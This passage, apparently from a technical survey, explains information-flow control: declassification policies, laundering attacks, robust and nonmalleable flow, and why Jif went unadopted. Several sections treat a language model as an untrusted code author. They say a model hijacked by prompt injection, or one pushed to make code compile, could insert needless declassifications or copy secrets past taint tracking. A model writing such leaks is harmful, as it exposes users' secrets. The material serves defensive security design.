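A limit on guesses protects the first handler fairly well and the second hardly at all. But a checker that only tracks labels treats them identically, because both use `declassify` to turn a secret expression into a public value with the programmer's permission.

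### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted the many proposed policies by whether they govern what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. A policy that covers only one of these can still allow releases that are wrong in the other respects. The card-number example below is theirs, and the other examples apply the same idea to the bank.

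| Question | A policy that answers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What | The purchase log may contain at most four digits of a card number | An attacker asks for different digits at each purchase and collects the whole number |
| Who | Only code with the bank's authority may declassify a PIN | That code releases the whole PIN by mistake |
| Where | Only `check_pin` may declassify a PIN | `check_pin` declassifies `guess < pin` |
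| When | Account details go out only after a correct PIN | The reply includes details that the customer didn't need |

This scheme counts "how much" as part of "what", so the bit counts seem to belong there. The PIN example fits less neatly. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that an equality test can in principle reveal everything about a secret to someone who chooses enough guesses. If a policy restricts only what the attacker could eventually learn, then permitting `guess = pin` for every guess is the same as permitting the release of the PIN, and permitting `guess < pin` is no worse. The difference between five days and nine years is one of speed, which they put under "when".

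Many tools restrict only where in the code a release can happen. JSFlow, a JavaScript interpreter that tracks labels as a program runs, lets information out wherever the code uses `declassify`. *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control* (Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld, 2018) shows that JSFlow accepts both a program that declassifies an average salary and one that declassifies a whole password. The paper recommends keeping the policy separate from untrusted code, since an untrusted author who can write the exceptions can release anything.

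### Laundering a secret through a permitted release

A program can also leak through a declassification that looks entirely reasonable. Sabelfeld and Myers' main example publishes the average of n salaries, stored in secret variables `h1` to `hn`:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn) / n)
```

Now put one line in front of it:

```
h2 := h1; h3 := h1; ...; hn := h1
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn) / n)
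```

Each new assignment copies one secret variable into another, which the typing rules allow. The declassification hasn't changed, so a reviewer who looks only at that line would approve it. But the "average" it releases is now the first employee's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a *laundering* attack.

Their remedy, *delimited release*, adds one condition to the definition of noninterference. In the earlier notation, where μ ≈ ν means that two memories agree on public variables, a program c satisfies delimited release if for all μ and ν:

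> If μ ≈ ν, **and every declassified expression in c has the same value in μ as in ν**, and c started in μ finishes in μ′, and c started in ν finishes in ν′, then μ′ ≈ ν′.

μ and ν are the memories at the start of the run, before the program has moved any data. Suppose the first two employees earn 2 and 3 in μ, and 3 and 2 in ν, while everything else is the same. The average is the same in both, so the program must give the same public result for both. The honest program does, but the laundering program fails because it publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other. With more than two labels, an observer's guarantee accounts only for the declassifications that this observer can see.

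A program that satisfies ordinary noninterference also satisfies delimited release, and the two definitions coincide for programs without any declassifications.

The type system that enforces the condition needs only a little extra bookkeeping. For each command it collects two sets: U, the variables that the command assigns to, and D, the variables that appear inside its `declassify` expressions. It then adds two rules to the usual ones:

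- In a sequence `c1; c2`, no variable in the U of `c1` may be in the D of `c2`.
- In a loop, no variable in the U of the body may be in the D of the body or of the loop's condition, because the body may run again.

A program may not declassify a variable after changing it. The laundering program assigns to `h2` and then declassifies an expression containing `h2`, so the checker rejects it.

The rule also affects the bank. It would be natural to keep the old handler and add a line at the end:

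```
1  if guess = pin then ok := 1 else ok := 0
2  reply := declassify(ok)
```

This fails because line 1 assigns to `ok`. The programmer has to write `reply := declassify(guess = pin)` instead. That is mildly annoying, but a reader can see from the new line what the bank is releasing, which isn't clear from `declassify(ok)`.

Loops are where the rule matters most. In another of Sabelfeld and Myers' examples, `h` is the secret amount in an electronic wallet, `k` is the public price of an item and `l` is the public total spent so far:

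```
if declassify(h >= k) then h := h - k; l := l + k
```

This is an ordinary purchase and satisfies delimited release. The attack puts the same line inside a loop, starting with `l` at 0 and setting `k` to successively smaller powers of two. Each round reveals one binary digit of `h`, and at the end `l` equals the original amount. The type system rejects the loop because its body changes both `h` and `k`. For the same reason, it rejects a loop that tries all 10,000 values of `n` in `declassify(pin = n)`.

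The checker also rejects an honest shop's program if it lets a customer buy two items in one run, because the first purchase changes `h` before the second test. If the items cost the same, the program also violates the definition, because whether the customer can afford two reveals more than whether the customer can afford one. The shop would have to explicitly declassify whether the customer can afford two.

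The type system is sometimes stricter than the definition requires. It rejects a program that replaces `h` with its parity (odd or even) and then declassifies the result, even though the definition would permit declassifying the original `h`, which reveals more.

Delimited release still allows a lot of leakage. It accepts `declassify(guess < pin)` because that is the declared release. It also covers only one run of a program, so an attacker who sends the handler 14 separate requests gets the PIN even though every run satisfies the condition. It can't express "either of these two secrets, but not both" either. If each branch of an `if` declassifies a different secret, the definition counts both as released.

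A stranger gap in the definition involves hashing. A hash function turns a password into a scrambled value from which nobody can feasibly recover the password. Suppose a program declassifies the hash of a password, and no other password has the same hash. Two memories that agree on the hash then agree on the password, so the definition also permits the program to publish the password itself, regardless of how hard it would be to compute from the hash. Sabelfeld and Sands treat this as a violation of the general principle that a permitted release shouldn't mask other leaks.

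The type system avoids that mistake because it still rejects a direct assignment of the password to a public variable. A tool that tests the definition by comparing pairs of runs would miss that assignment. *Localized Delimited Release*, by Askarov and Sabelfeld, strengthens the definition by combining "what" with "where".

### Keeping the attacker's hands off the release

In the card-number example, the attacker stays within the four-digit limit but does damage by choosing which digits are released. Zdancewic and Myers proposed *robust declassification* in 2001 to prevent this kind of influence. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, later turned it into a property of programs that a type system can enforce.

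Every variable now has an integrity label as well as a secrecy label. The attacker can read public variables and change untrusted ones. The attacker also writes part of the program. Myers and colleagues represent the trusted code as a program with gaps, marked `[•]`, and the attacker may fill each gap with any code that follows certain restrictions. In the simplest version, this code may read and write only variables that are both public and untrusted, and it may not contain `declassify`. The program is robust if, for all memories μ and ν and all attacks a and a′:

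> If the attacker can't tell μ from ν when a fills the gaps, the attacker can't tell them apart when a′ fills them either.

The comparison covers every assignment to a public variable during the run, and it still ignores leaks through timing and termination. One possible attack is to fill every gap with `skip`, do nothing and read whatever comes out. Robustness means that no cleverer attack would reveal more than that. Here is a short example:

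```
[•]
if x = 1 then y := declassify(z)
```

If `x` is untrusted, the program isn't robust, because the attacker can write `x := 0` in the gap and learn nothing, or `x := 1` and learn `z`. If `x` is trusted, no attack can change it, so the program is robust even though it may publish all of `z`.

The type system allows a declassification only if the data is trusted, so that the attacker can't swap in another secret, and the pc is trusted, so that the attacker can't decide whether the release happens. An earlier type system of Zdancewic's checked only the pc, so it accepted a program in which an untrusted variable selected one of two secrets and a trusted line then released the selected one. The type system also forbids gaps inside a branch that depends on a secret, because the attacker could learn which branch the program took from whether the inserted code ran.

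### When a language model fills the gaps

Myers and colleagues had distributed systems in mind, in which some of the code runs on machines that belong to other people. Their model also fits a bank whose staff write the few lines that touch the PIN and ask a language model to write the rest. The model's code goes in the gaps:

```
1  while tries < 3 do
2      [•]                              # read and tidy the guess
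3      reply := declassify(guess = pin)
4      tries := tries + 1
5      [•]                              # word the message
```

Let `pin` be secret and trusted, `tries` and `reply` public and trusted, and `guess` public and untrusted. The condition covers every program that could go in the gaps, so the bank doesn't have to know whether the model is careless or an attacker has hijacked it through prompt injection. This protects the bank much better than taint tracking, which a deliberate leak can evade. The bank still has to check the model's code, because the theorem doesn't cover code that can use `declassify` or overwrite `pin`.

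The checker rejects line 3 because the guess is untrusted and affects what the line releases. Strictly speaking, the rejection is justified, since whoever chooses the guess chooses which fact about the PIN to learn. But a login check isn't much use unless outsiders can choose their guess.

The bank therefore has to endorse the guess first:

```
3a     g := endorse(guess)
3b     reply := declassify(g = pin)
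```

Here `g` is public and trusted. Myers and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *qualified robustness*. Its definition treats an endorsed expression as if it could return any value, so the attacker's control over that value no longer counts as a violation. They illustrate it with the game of Battleship, in which the opponent must be able to choose a square and learn whether it contains a ship. The program endorses the choice of square, but the opponent still can't make the program reveal the rest of the board.

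With the endorsement in place, the checker accepts the handler, and the guarantee has some practical value. If somebody labels `tries` as untrusted so that the model's code can manage the counter, the loop condition becomes untrusted too. That makes the pc untrusted inside the loop, so the checker rejects both the endorsement and the declassification. Whatever else the model's code does, it can choose only three guesses and can't give itself 10,000 attempts.

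The model's code can also handle secrets, within limits. Myers and colleagues prove the theorem for a broader class of attacks, in which the attacker's code may compute with secret data as long as it passes the ordinary flow rules and assigns only to untrusted variables. A model could therefore write the code that formats a customer's account history, but the checker would reject trusted code that released the formatted text without first endorsing it.

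Robustness doesn't limit how much the trusted lines release. If the bank's own programmer changes line 3b to `declassify(g < pin)`, each run reveals up to three bits and the program still passes. It also passes with `declassify(pin)`, because no attack can make that line release more. Delimited release would reject the laundering program no matter who wrote it, but it doesn't depend on who chooses the inputs. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest combining the two conditions, which seems right for code that a model helps to write.

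Qualified robustness has another weakness. Its definition treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, so a branch that never runs in practice counts as reachable. If that branch releases a secret, the secret counts as already known to the attacker, and the definition allows a second release elsewhere that the attacker actually controls. Myers and colleagues' type system rejects their examples of this, so, as with hashing, the rules are safer than the definition they enforce.

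### Endorsing something that its author couldn't read

The bank's handler gives `guess` a public label. A careful programmer might object that most guesses are correct PINs, which customers type every day, and that a log of guesses would be nearly as dangerous as a log of PINs. Changing the label to secret looks like an improvement. In fact it lets the model's code put this in the first gap:

```
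guess := pin
```

The assignment copies the PIN, a trusted secret, into the guess, an untrusted secret variable, which is a legal flow. The bank's code then endorses the guess, compares the PIN with itself and replies "yes", so anyone can log in. The reply is the same for every PIN and therefore reveals nothing about it. For that reason, robust declassification doesn't forbid the attack. But the bank trusts a "yes" on the assumption that whoever supplied the guess must have known the PIN, and the attack makes that assumption false.

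*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes this attack on a password checker and proposes a rule against it, *transparent endorsement*. A program may endorse data only if the people who could have written it could also have read it. A secret `guess` fails because the attacker's code could write it but not read it. If the label on `guess` lets the customer who typed it read it, the endorsement passes, and the flow from `pin` to `guess` fails instead. The programmer's worry about logs was reasonable, but the right label lets only the customer read `guess`.

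Their second example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer they both trust. Alice submits her bid under a label that prevents either of them from reading it alone. Bob can't read it, but the flow rules let him compute with it, so he submits `a_bid + 1`. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, opens both bids and declares Bob the winner. With transparent endorsement, the auctioneer can't endorse Bob's bid, because it might depend on a number he couldn't read. The fix is to label each bid as belonging to its bidder alone.

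Cecchetti and colleagues also revisit an older puzzle. A program generates a random secret bit x, shows it to an insider, reads a number y back from the insider, and publishes the exclusive or of x and the last bit of y (1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they match). The random bit is supposed to hide y. But an insider who wants to leak another secret bit z can send the exclusive or of z and x as y. The two copies of x then cancel out, so the program publishes z. Here too the program has implicitly endorsed secret data from somebody it shouldn't trust.

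A program that satisfies both robust declassification and transparent endorsement has *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes the same gap in its own language, and notes that earlier definitions of robust declassification don't always close it when they permit endorsement.

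Cecchetti and colleagues prove that, under the combined rules, data that is both secret from an attacker and open to that attacker's influence can never become public or trusted, whatever instructions the program contains. This restriction stops all three attacks, but it also means that if a model's untrusted code reads customer records and writes a summary for an outsider, the bank's own code cannot release the summary. Such summaries are one of the main reasons to use an agent. The bank would have to summarise the records in trusted code or accept a weaker condition.

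Testing helps even less with nonmalleable flow than with noninterference. Two runs with different PINs can refute noninterference, but refuting nonmalleable flow can take four, because a tester has to vary the attack as well as the starting data. Cecchetti and colleagues instead enforce the condition with types, in a Haskell library that they tried on a small web application. Like robustness, nonmalleable flow doesn't limit the size of a release, so a login check that satisfies it with `=` also satisfies it with `<`.

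### Releases whose rules change over time

All of these conditions assume that a variable's label stays the same for the whole run, but real permissions often change. Auction bids are secret until bidding closes and public afterwards. A shop may use a card number until the payment goes through and should then forget it. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) presents the first type system for a general policy of this kind. Li and Zhang had defined the policy earlier, without a way to enforce it.

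A label in their language can contain a condition, such as "secret until `release`, then public". The condition refers to *security events*, which are special switches that only the commands `eventon` and `eventoff` can change. A label can change once or switch back and forth, and it can become stricter as well as looser. When a label becomes stricter, the programmer also decides what happens to information that has already gone out:

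- Under a *transient* policy, the program may not reveal it again. This suits the card number, which the shop should no longer be able to print after the payment.
- Under a *persistent* policy, it may. Ching and Zhang's example is a library reader who returns a book but keeps the notes taken from it. The program may show the notes again, but not the rest of the book.

The checker can't always determine which events hold at a given line, so each output command lists the events it relies on. The checker assumes those events hold when checking whether the output is safe, and the running program then tests them. If one doesn't hold, the command does nothing. A line that tries to publish the winning bid before bidding closes may compile, but it won't print the bid. This is safe, though it could make bugs hard to find, since a programmer who lists the wrong event gets no output and no error message.

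Ching and Zhang proved that every program their type system accepts satisfies the policy. The usual proof for noninterference doesn't work here because it relies on a fixed set of public variables. They built a prototype for Rust and used it to check versions of a conference reviewing system and of Civitas, a voting system first written in Jif, with little added running time.

The type system catches bids that go out too early and card numbers that go out too late, as long as the program turns events on and off at the right moments, but it doesn't check that timing. `eventon(release)` may appear anywhere the pc is public, and no rule requires bidding to be over first. If a model writes that command on the first line, the program passes the check and can publish every bid as it arrives.

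## Why programmers did not adopt these languages

By 2005 there were working compilers for Jif and for Flow Caml, which adds similar labels to the functional language Caml, but hardly anyone outside research used them. Askarov and Sabelfeld, who wrote an online poker program in Jif that year, quoted another researcher's complaint that such tools had not been "widely (or even narrowly!) used".

The likely reasons include the work of writing labels, false alarms, libraries that come without labels, and the difficulty of deciding on a policy. The checks may also have found too few serious leaks to be worth the trouble. The evidence is indirect because it comes from researchers who wrote programs in Jif or ran checkers on other people's code, not from programmers who considered such a language and turned it down. It also dates from before language models wrote much software, so some of it may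 not apply to them.

### Writing real programs in Jif

Askarov and Sabelfeld's program lets two people play poker online without a trusted dealer. Each player's cards and keys must stay secret from the other. They wrote it in Java first, partly because debugging Jif was burdensome, and then converted it to Jif. They had to label fields, arguments and return values, handle exceptions that Java would have let them ignore, and write labelled descriptions of the Java library classes they used. One new label often forced changes to others, so they went through the code repeatedly.

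Arrays caused extra work. Jif does not let a program treat a public array as secret, so the programmer has to copy the array one element at a time. Public data may always flow into secret variables, but in Java the old and new names would refer to the same piece of memory, and a program could write a secret value under the secret name and read it back under the public one. Releasing a large object takes similar code, with a separate declassification for each field.

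The main class has 14 declassifications. Eight of them release signatures, encrypted cards and other data that the protocol has to send. Two release values that were already public, such as a public key stored in the same object as the private one. One reports whether a step succeeded, and three reveal a player's key and shuffle after the game so that the opponent can check for cheating. Jif could not require those three to wait until the end of the game, so Askarov and Sabelfeld added a run-time flag that raises an exception if the program tries to continue playing after releasing them.

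This work let the compiler find leaks in the Java version. An error in a calculation on secret data could reach public code as an exception, along with a record of where it happened. The programmers saw no obvious way to exploit this.

A year later, Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006), in *From languages to systems*, described JPmail, an email client written in Jif. They called it the first real-world application in a language of this kind and dismissed earlier ones as "toy" programs. Jif gave them the basic means to control individual flows, but they had to add tools, services and language extensions before they could state and enforce a policy for email. An email client also has to declassify data, because its messages cross a public network. The checker keeps the secret label even on an encrypted message, since the encrypted text depends on the original. The program therefore needs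 *declassifiers*, which are approved functions, such as encryption, whose output it may release.

In a follow-up paper, *From Trusted to Secure*, Hicks, Rueda and colleagues admitted that programming in Jif "can be a frustrating endeavor", though they found it workable for small utilities and some user applications. One of their test programs was a Jif version of logrotate, a Linux utility that manages old log files. The operating system already put security labels on files, but the researchers had to build the software that carried those labels into a Jif program and checked that the system's rules agreed with the program's. Without it, a program could pass the compiler and still copy a confidential log into a file that everyone can read.

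Chong and colleagues give the most detailed numbers. They used SIF, their framework for writing web applications in Jif, to build a shared calendar and a mail system in which reviewers may have to approve a message before delivery. The two applications share a library for managing users.

| | Lines of code | Lines with labels | `declassify` and `endorse` instructions | Distinct releases or endorsements |
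|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail system | 1,325 | 277 | 76 | 14 |
| Calendar | 1,779 | 443 | 73 | 17 |
| User library | 925 | 283 | 31 | 8 |
| Total | 4,029 | 1,003 | 180 | 39 |

A quarter of the lines of code carried a label, even though the Jif compiler fills in many labels. The programmers had extended the language themselves, yet they sometimes changed the labels on a method several times, while writing it and again while calling it, because they noticed flows they hadn't considered in the design. Other programmers would probably have found the work harder.

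Speed was a smaller problem. At its peak the calendar handled 1,503 requests per second, compared with 2,010 for a similar program in plain Java.

### Alarms about errors that can't happen

False alarms are the best-measured obstacle. In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues examined what the standard typing rules would report about mature Java code written without labels in mind. They chose three login methods from J2SSH, a library for remote logins, and the RSA encryption, DES encryption and MD5 hashing routines from Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library.

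In one study, researchers marked as secret the login system's internal information, the cryptographic keys, and the data to be encrypted or hashed. They marked the outputs as public. They then traced flows through the whole program with JLift, a tool built on the Jif compiler, so they didn't have to rewrite the program in Jif. They checked the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as true if the program could actually take the path that triggered it.

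JLift raised 887 alarms, of which 162 were true and 725 false. Implicit flows accounted for 870 of the 887, including every false one.

| Source of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary branches and loops | 46 | 14 |
| Possible use of a missing object (null pointer) | 475 | 455 |
| Possible array position out of range | 233 | 204 |
| Other unchecked exceptions | 49 | 47 |
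| Exceptions raised explicitly or by library calls | 67 | 0, by definition |

(The paper's own breakdown accounts for 720 of the 725 false alarms.)

*Unchecked exceptions* are errors that Java doesn't require a programmer to handle, such as using an object that doesn't exist. They caused 757 alarms, 706 of them false. The typing rules treat any operation that might fail as a hidden branch. When such an operation comes after a test of a secret, it raises the program-counter label for the code that follows, and each later operation that might fail produces another alarm.

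A person can often see that the error is impossible, but only by looking elsewhere in the program. One J2SSH function takes a number and creates an array three quarters that size, which would raise an exception if the number were negative. The number is never negative, because the login code always passes in the length of an existing array. Nearly every line of the DES code that prepares the key produced such an alarm. Ruling those out requires knowing the contents of several fixed tables and the range of every loop counter.

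An alarm counted as true if the program could violate noninterference, so the 162 true alarms don't amount to 162 vulnerabilities. By that standard, the bank's yes-or-no answer to a PIN is a true leak. Most of the true implicit flows were technicalities. For example, the size of the DES output depends on the size of the secret input. Some login messages revealed that a username was valid, but only to someone who had already given the right password. King and colleagues did not judge how severe the leaks were. True alarms were 18% of the total, so the share that a programmer would have wanted to fix was probably well below that.

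People who did write in Jif found ways to avoid the checker's errors. King and colleagues found 568 empty `catch` blocks, which intercept an exception and do nothing, in the voting system Civitas, which has over 13,000 lines of Jif. In 429 of them the programmers had named the exception `imposs`, for impossible, and in another 13 `unlikely`. Ignoring an exception this way is safe for secrecy, because an exception that goes no further can't affect which public lines run later. It's less safe for the voting system, because if one of the "impossible" errors did happen, the program would continue without reporting it.

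However, false alarms from exceptions can't be the whole explanation. King and colleagues note that Flow Caml avoids the null-pointer problem because Caml has no null pointers, and Flow Caml didn't catch on either. The comparison isn't conclusive, because far fewer people program in Caml than in Java.

### Whether implicit flows were worth tracking

None of the 17 alarms about explicit flows in that study was false. A tool that tracked only explicit flows would have been pleasant to use, but its value would also depend on how many leaks it missed.

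Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, studied this question in 56 programs with known security problems. In 19 of them an attacker could inject code, and in 20 an attacker could stall a server with input that takes extremely long to process. Seven exposed leftover data from the computer's memory. The remaining ten were browser scripts that gather private information about visitors, such as which links they have followed.

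The researchers labelled data while the programs ran and split implicit flows into two kinds. In the bank's friendly hint, setting `too_low` to `True` is an *observable* implicit flow because the assignment runs. Leaving it at `False` is a *hidden* implicit flow.

Taint tracking alone found the known problem in all 46 server-side programs. In the browser scripts, the tool found some leaks only when it also followed observable implicit flows. Hidden implicit flows occurred in only five of the 56 programs, and following them revealed no additional security problems.

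Tracking implicit flows increased *label creep*, the steady spread of secret or untrusted labels until too much data carries them. Staicu and colleagues measured label creep as the share of all assignments that wrote labelled data. This share was on average 45.4% lower with taint tracking than when observable implicit flows were included. They summarise this as an increase of over 40% from tracking implicit flows, although the increase would be larger if measured from the lower figure. Adding hidden flows made almost no further difference. Computation also increased for the browser scripts, where the average number of operations that the tool had to track rose from 5,919 to 19,555.

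Label creep can cause false alarms. In one database library, an attacker's query determines which branch runs, and that branch stores constants in an object. A tool that follows implicit flows marks those constants as untrusted. If the program later executed one of them as code, the tool would report an injection, even though the attacker could control only whether that code ran, not what it contained.

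The result about hidden flows is weaker than it looks, because the study included only programs with known problems. If people mostly find problems by following explicit flows, the sample will contain few of any other kind. The tool's ability to detect hidden flows also depended on how many branches its tests covered. In five of the ten browser scripts, the tests never ran both sides of any branch that depended on labelled data. Staicu and colleagues claim only that they saw no problem involving hidden flows in their data.

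### How both studies can be right

King and colleagues found that 145 of the 162 true leaks in the routines they studied were implicit. Staicu and colleagues, who investigated a different question in different programs, found that implicit flows added only false alarms in most of those programs.

| | King and colleagues | Staicu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Six login and cryptography routines in Java | 56 JavaScript programs with known flaws |
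| Most common policy | Secrets must not affect public results | Untrusted input must not reach a sensitive operation |
| Method | Examines every path before the program runs | Follows the paths that tests take |
| What counts as a real problem | Any violation of noninterference that can happen | A vulnerability that somebody had already found |

Login code turns a secret into a yes or a no, so its leaks are bound to be mostly implicit. Someone attacking a server usually wants to control the text of a command that it executes. Choosing between two harmless commands is of little use to the attacker, so the flows that matter in such attacks are explicit.

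Browser scripts are the exception, because they handle private data and their authors may be hostile. Browsers already block some of the direct routes to that data. For instance, a script can't read the contents of an image from another site, but it can measure the image's width and infer whether the visitor is logged in there. Implicit flows mattered most where the direct route was blocked and the code's author still wanted the data.

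The evidence suggests that ignoring implicit flows was a reasonable choice for ordinary software written by honest programmers. It's a worse choice for code that handles PINs, and worse still if the author might be an attacker.

### Libraries without labels and policies that nobody has stated

Java's libraries came without labels, so Chong and colleagues had to write 960 lines of declarations for the Java classes that SIF applications use. They also had to block access to some features of the underlying web framework, because nobody could reason about the flows through them.

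The compiler trusts these declarations without examining the code behind them. Askarov and Sabelfeld found a mistake in one that came with Jif. `System.arraycopy` copies one array into another, but its declaration described it as having no side effects. A program could therefore copy a secret array into a public one with a single call, and the compiler would accept it.

King and colleagues avoided writing declarations by giving each library object a single label and applying it to everything that went in or came out. This prevents a program from removing a secret's label by passing the secret through a library. It also makes the labels somewhat less precise, because if one value is secret, everything else the object returns is labeled secret too.

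A harder problem is deciding what the labels should be. In the SIF mail system, suppose Alice writes to Bob and the organisation's rules require Rita to approve the message first. In the notation used earlier, the message starts with the label

> `{alice: bob, rita; rita: rita}`

Alice's policy allows Bob and Rita to read the message, but Rita's policy allows only Rita. Both policies apply, so only Rita can read it at first. When she approves it, the program uses her authority to remove her policy. This leaves `{alice: bob, rita}`, so Bob can read it too. Labels express this rule neatly, but the programmer must first know the rule and then notice that a label can express it.

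In the SIF applications, the number of declassifications and endorsements depended heavily on how the programmers labelled data. Chong and colleagues attribute 26 of the 39 to access control. For example, they labelled the set of all calendar events as belonging to the application itself, so showing anyone an event required a declassification. A different label would have required fewer declassifications but protected the set less well.

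Another 12 releases are part of what the applications do. Adding a person to a calendar event, for example, lets that person see its details, and a better compiler wouldn't change that. Only one of the 39 releases was needed because the compiler failed to recognise safe code. King and colleagues had hundreds of false alarms, but Chong and colleagues wrote their applications for Jif from the start and avoided false alarms by adapting how they wrote the code. They learned, for instance, to test whether an object exists before using it, because the compiler can then rule out the exception.

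### What programmers used instead

Programmers did adopt explicit-flow tracking, the part of the idea that takes less effort. Perl and Ruby offered a taint mode, and commercial scanners tracked explicit flows in other languages. In 2008, King and colleagues knew of no mainstream tool that checked implicit flows. In 2019, Staicu and colleagues still described taint analysis as widely used and fuller tracking as rare in practice.

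Cqual, a research tool for C programs, shows why this was easier to accept. In C, an attacker who controls the first argument of the printing function `printf` may be able to read or corrupt the program's memory. To look for this flaw, someone marks that argument as "untainted" and the results of functions that read outside input as "tainted". Cqual then searches the program for a route from the tainted results to the untainted argument. A handful of marks on library functions can serve many programs, whereas the SIF applications needed labels on a quarter of their own lines. However, Cqual accepts a program that prints "greater" or "smaller" depending on a secret number, which leaks information in the same way as the bank's friendly hint.

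Taint scanners also come with their policy largely built in. Nearly every web application needs to keep user input out of its database commands, so a scanner's maker can write that rule once for all customers. No such rule exists for which employees may see which customer's record. Chong and colleagues observe that the scanners of their day had found previously unknown bugs in web applications, but labelled data only as tainted or untainted and didn't address secrecy.

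Meta has built a more ambitious system for its own data, called Policy Zones, which it described on its engineering blog in 2024. By Meta's account, Policy Zones tracks labelled data through the company's services while they run, to limit what the data is used for. Engineers first run the checks in a mode that only logs violations, and they turn on blocking after dealing with the logged flows. They can stop such a flow, extend the label to its destination, or reclassify it as no longer carrying the protected data, which amounts to a declassification. Meta's description of its own product isn't independent evidence of how many leaks the system prevents, but it does suggest that a large company can introduce flow labels into existing software if it doesn't require a complete set of labels at the start.

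### How the obstacles change when a model writes the code

Of these obstacles, the work of writing labels shrinks the most when a language model writes the code. The model can label a thousand lines, recompile, and revise a method's labels repeatedly. It can also write the tedious code that labels require, such as copying arrays one element at a time. Reading the labels takes as much work as before if a person still has to approve them. Nobody has time to do that when an agent runs a script immediately, so someone has to set the labels on the sources and sinks beforehand.

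False alarms are also less of a burden for a model, because it can restructure harmless code until the checker accepts it. But they could become more dangerous. King and colleagues' study found four false alarms for every true one. At that rate, dismissing an alarm is usually the right decision, and instructions to make the program compile give a model an incentive to dismiss them all. An empty `catch` block and a needless `declassify` both remove the error message, but the first does little harm to secrecy, while the second might publish the PIN. Choosing a language without null pointers avoids some of the alarms, and that change is easier for a model than for a team of Java programmers.

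Unlabelled libraries remain a problem, and for some programs the problem grows. A model could draft SIF's 960 lines of declarations quickly, but the compiler would accept them unchecked, as it did the faulty one for `arraycopy`. Somebody still has to compare each declaration with what the library does. For a bank's permanent software this is a finite job, since many programs can share the result. An agent that writes a new script for every request may use a different package each time, including ones nobody has labelled. The bank can limit it to an approved set, as SIF did with Java's web features. A model may comply with that restriction more readily than a human programmer would, but the restriction will rule out some tasks.

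Choosing the policy remains about as hard as before. A model can suggest that account numbers should be secret, and may well flag cases that a hurried programmer would forget. But it can't determine from the code whether the bank wants support staff to see a customer's full address. The total work could even increase if models make software so cheap that a bank has ten times as many programs, each with its own releases to approve.

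The shortage of example code may hinder models more than people. Programmers had few textbooks or colleagues to learn Jif from, but a person can learn a lot from a manual and a few sample programs. Language models learn programming largely from existing code, and very little Jif exists. Civitas and the SIF applications, two of the main examples, total about 17,000 lines. A model is therefore likely to write Jif less reliably than Java, although the compiler's error messages should help it correct some mistakes. Checkers that work as libraries inside popular languages avoid part of this problem, and experiments in which models write typed code measure it more directly.

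The benefit of the stricter check also changes when a model writes the code. Chong and colleagues designed SIF for programmers who are honest but make mistakes, and warned that a malicious one might be able to subvert it. With honest programmers, taint tracking caught nearly everything that Staicu and colleagues were looking for, so it's not surprising that few adopted a stricter check. A model that has read an attacker's instructions is more like someone who writes hostile browser scripts, and could get past a taint tracker by writing the loop that copies the PIN.

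## Checking flows inside ordinary languages

Jif and Flow Caml each came with a special compiler, so a team that wanted the check had to leave its usual language. Researchers have since rebuilt the check as libraries and analysers for languages that programmers already use. A library can do much of the checking because most typed languages let code hide a value from the rest of a program.

### A wrapper that only harmless code can open

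Suppose the bank keeps each PIN inside a wrapper type called `Secret`, whose contents are private. Passing a wrapped PIN to a logging function that expects a number then causes an ordinary type error, so the compiler rejects the line without any built-in rules about secrecy.

The program also has to compare the PIN with a guess, so some code must be able to open the wrapper. The library allows this only for a *pure function*, which computes a result and has no other effect, and the library wraps that result too. The function may branch on the PIN, but it can't write to a log, a network connection or a public variable, so nobody can see which branch ran except by opening the wrapped result. A Jif compiler uses the program-counter label to provide the same protection.

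Haskell suits this pattern because its functions have no side effects unless their types indicate otherwise, and several Haskell libraries use the pattern. In Java, C or Rust, any function might print something, and its type doesn't show whether it does. Lamba, Taylor and colleagues (2024) say in *Cocoon* that this is why earlier researchers had to modify the compilers of such languages. Their library, also called Cocoon, adds the missing check to Rust without modifying the compiler.

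### How Cocoon gets the Rust compiler to reject leaks

Here is the bank's PIN check in Rust with Cocoon:

```rust
fn check_pin(pin: &Secret<u32, Label_A>, guess: u32) -> bool {
    let ok = secret_block!(Label_A {
        wrap_secret(*unwrap_secret_ref(pin) == guess)
    });
    ok.declassify()
}
```

The type `Secret<u32, Label_A>` is a whole number labeled A. Only code inside a *secret block* can read the number, and whatever the block returns gets the block's label. The last line releases the answer, as every login check must.

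| What the code tries to do | Why it doesn't compile |
|---|---|
| Pass the wrapped PIN to a logging function | The function expects an ordinary number |
| Open the PIN outside a secret block | `unwrap_secret_ref` has no meaning there |
| Open data with label B in a block with label A | A block may open only data that is no more secret than its own label |
| Call the logging function inside a block | Nobody has marked that function as free of side effects |
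| Set the ordinary variable `too_low` inside a block | A block may change outside variables only if they are secret |

Rust's normal rules are enough for the first two rows. For the others, Cocoon uses *macros*, code that rewrites a program before the compiler checks its types.

A programmer marks a function with `#[side_effect_free_attr]` to use it inside a secret block. The macro behind this mark changes the function's return type, for example from `bool` to `Vetted<bool>`. Another macro rewrites every call inside a secret block to require a `Vetted` result. An unmarked function returns a plain `bool`, so the compiler reports a type mismatch.

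Adding the mark to the logging function wouldn't help, because the macro applies the same requirement to every call that function makes, and eventually it has to call an unmarked function that does the writing. A program can't forge a `Vetted` value unless it uses Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which turns off some of the compiler's protections. Lamba and colleagues compiled a list of functions in Rust's standard library that they judged harmless. They warn against including the sorting function, for example, because it runs comparison code that the program supplies, and that code could do anything.

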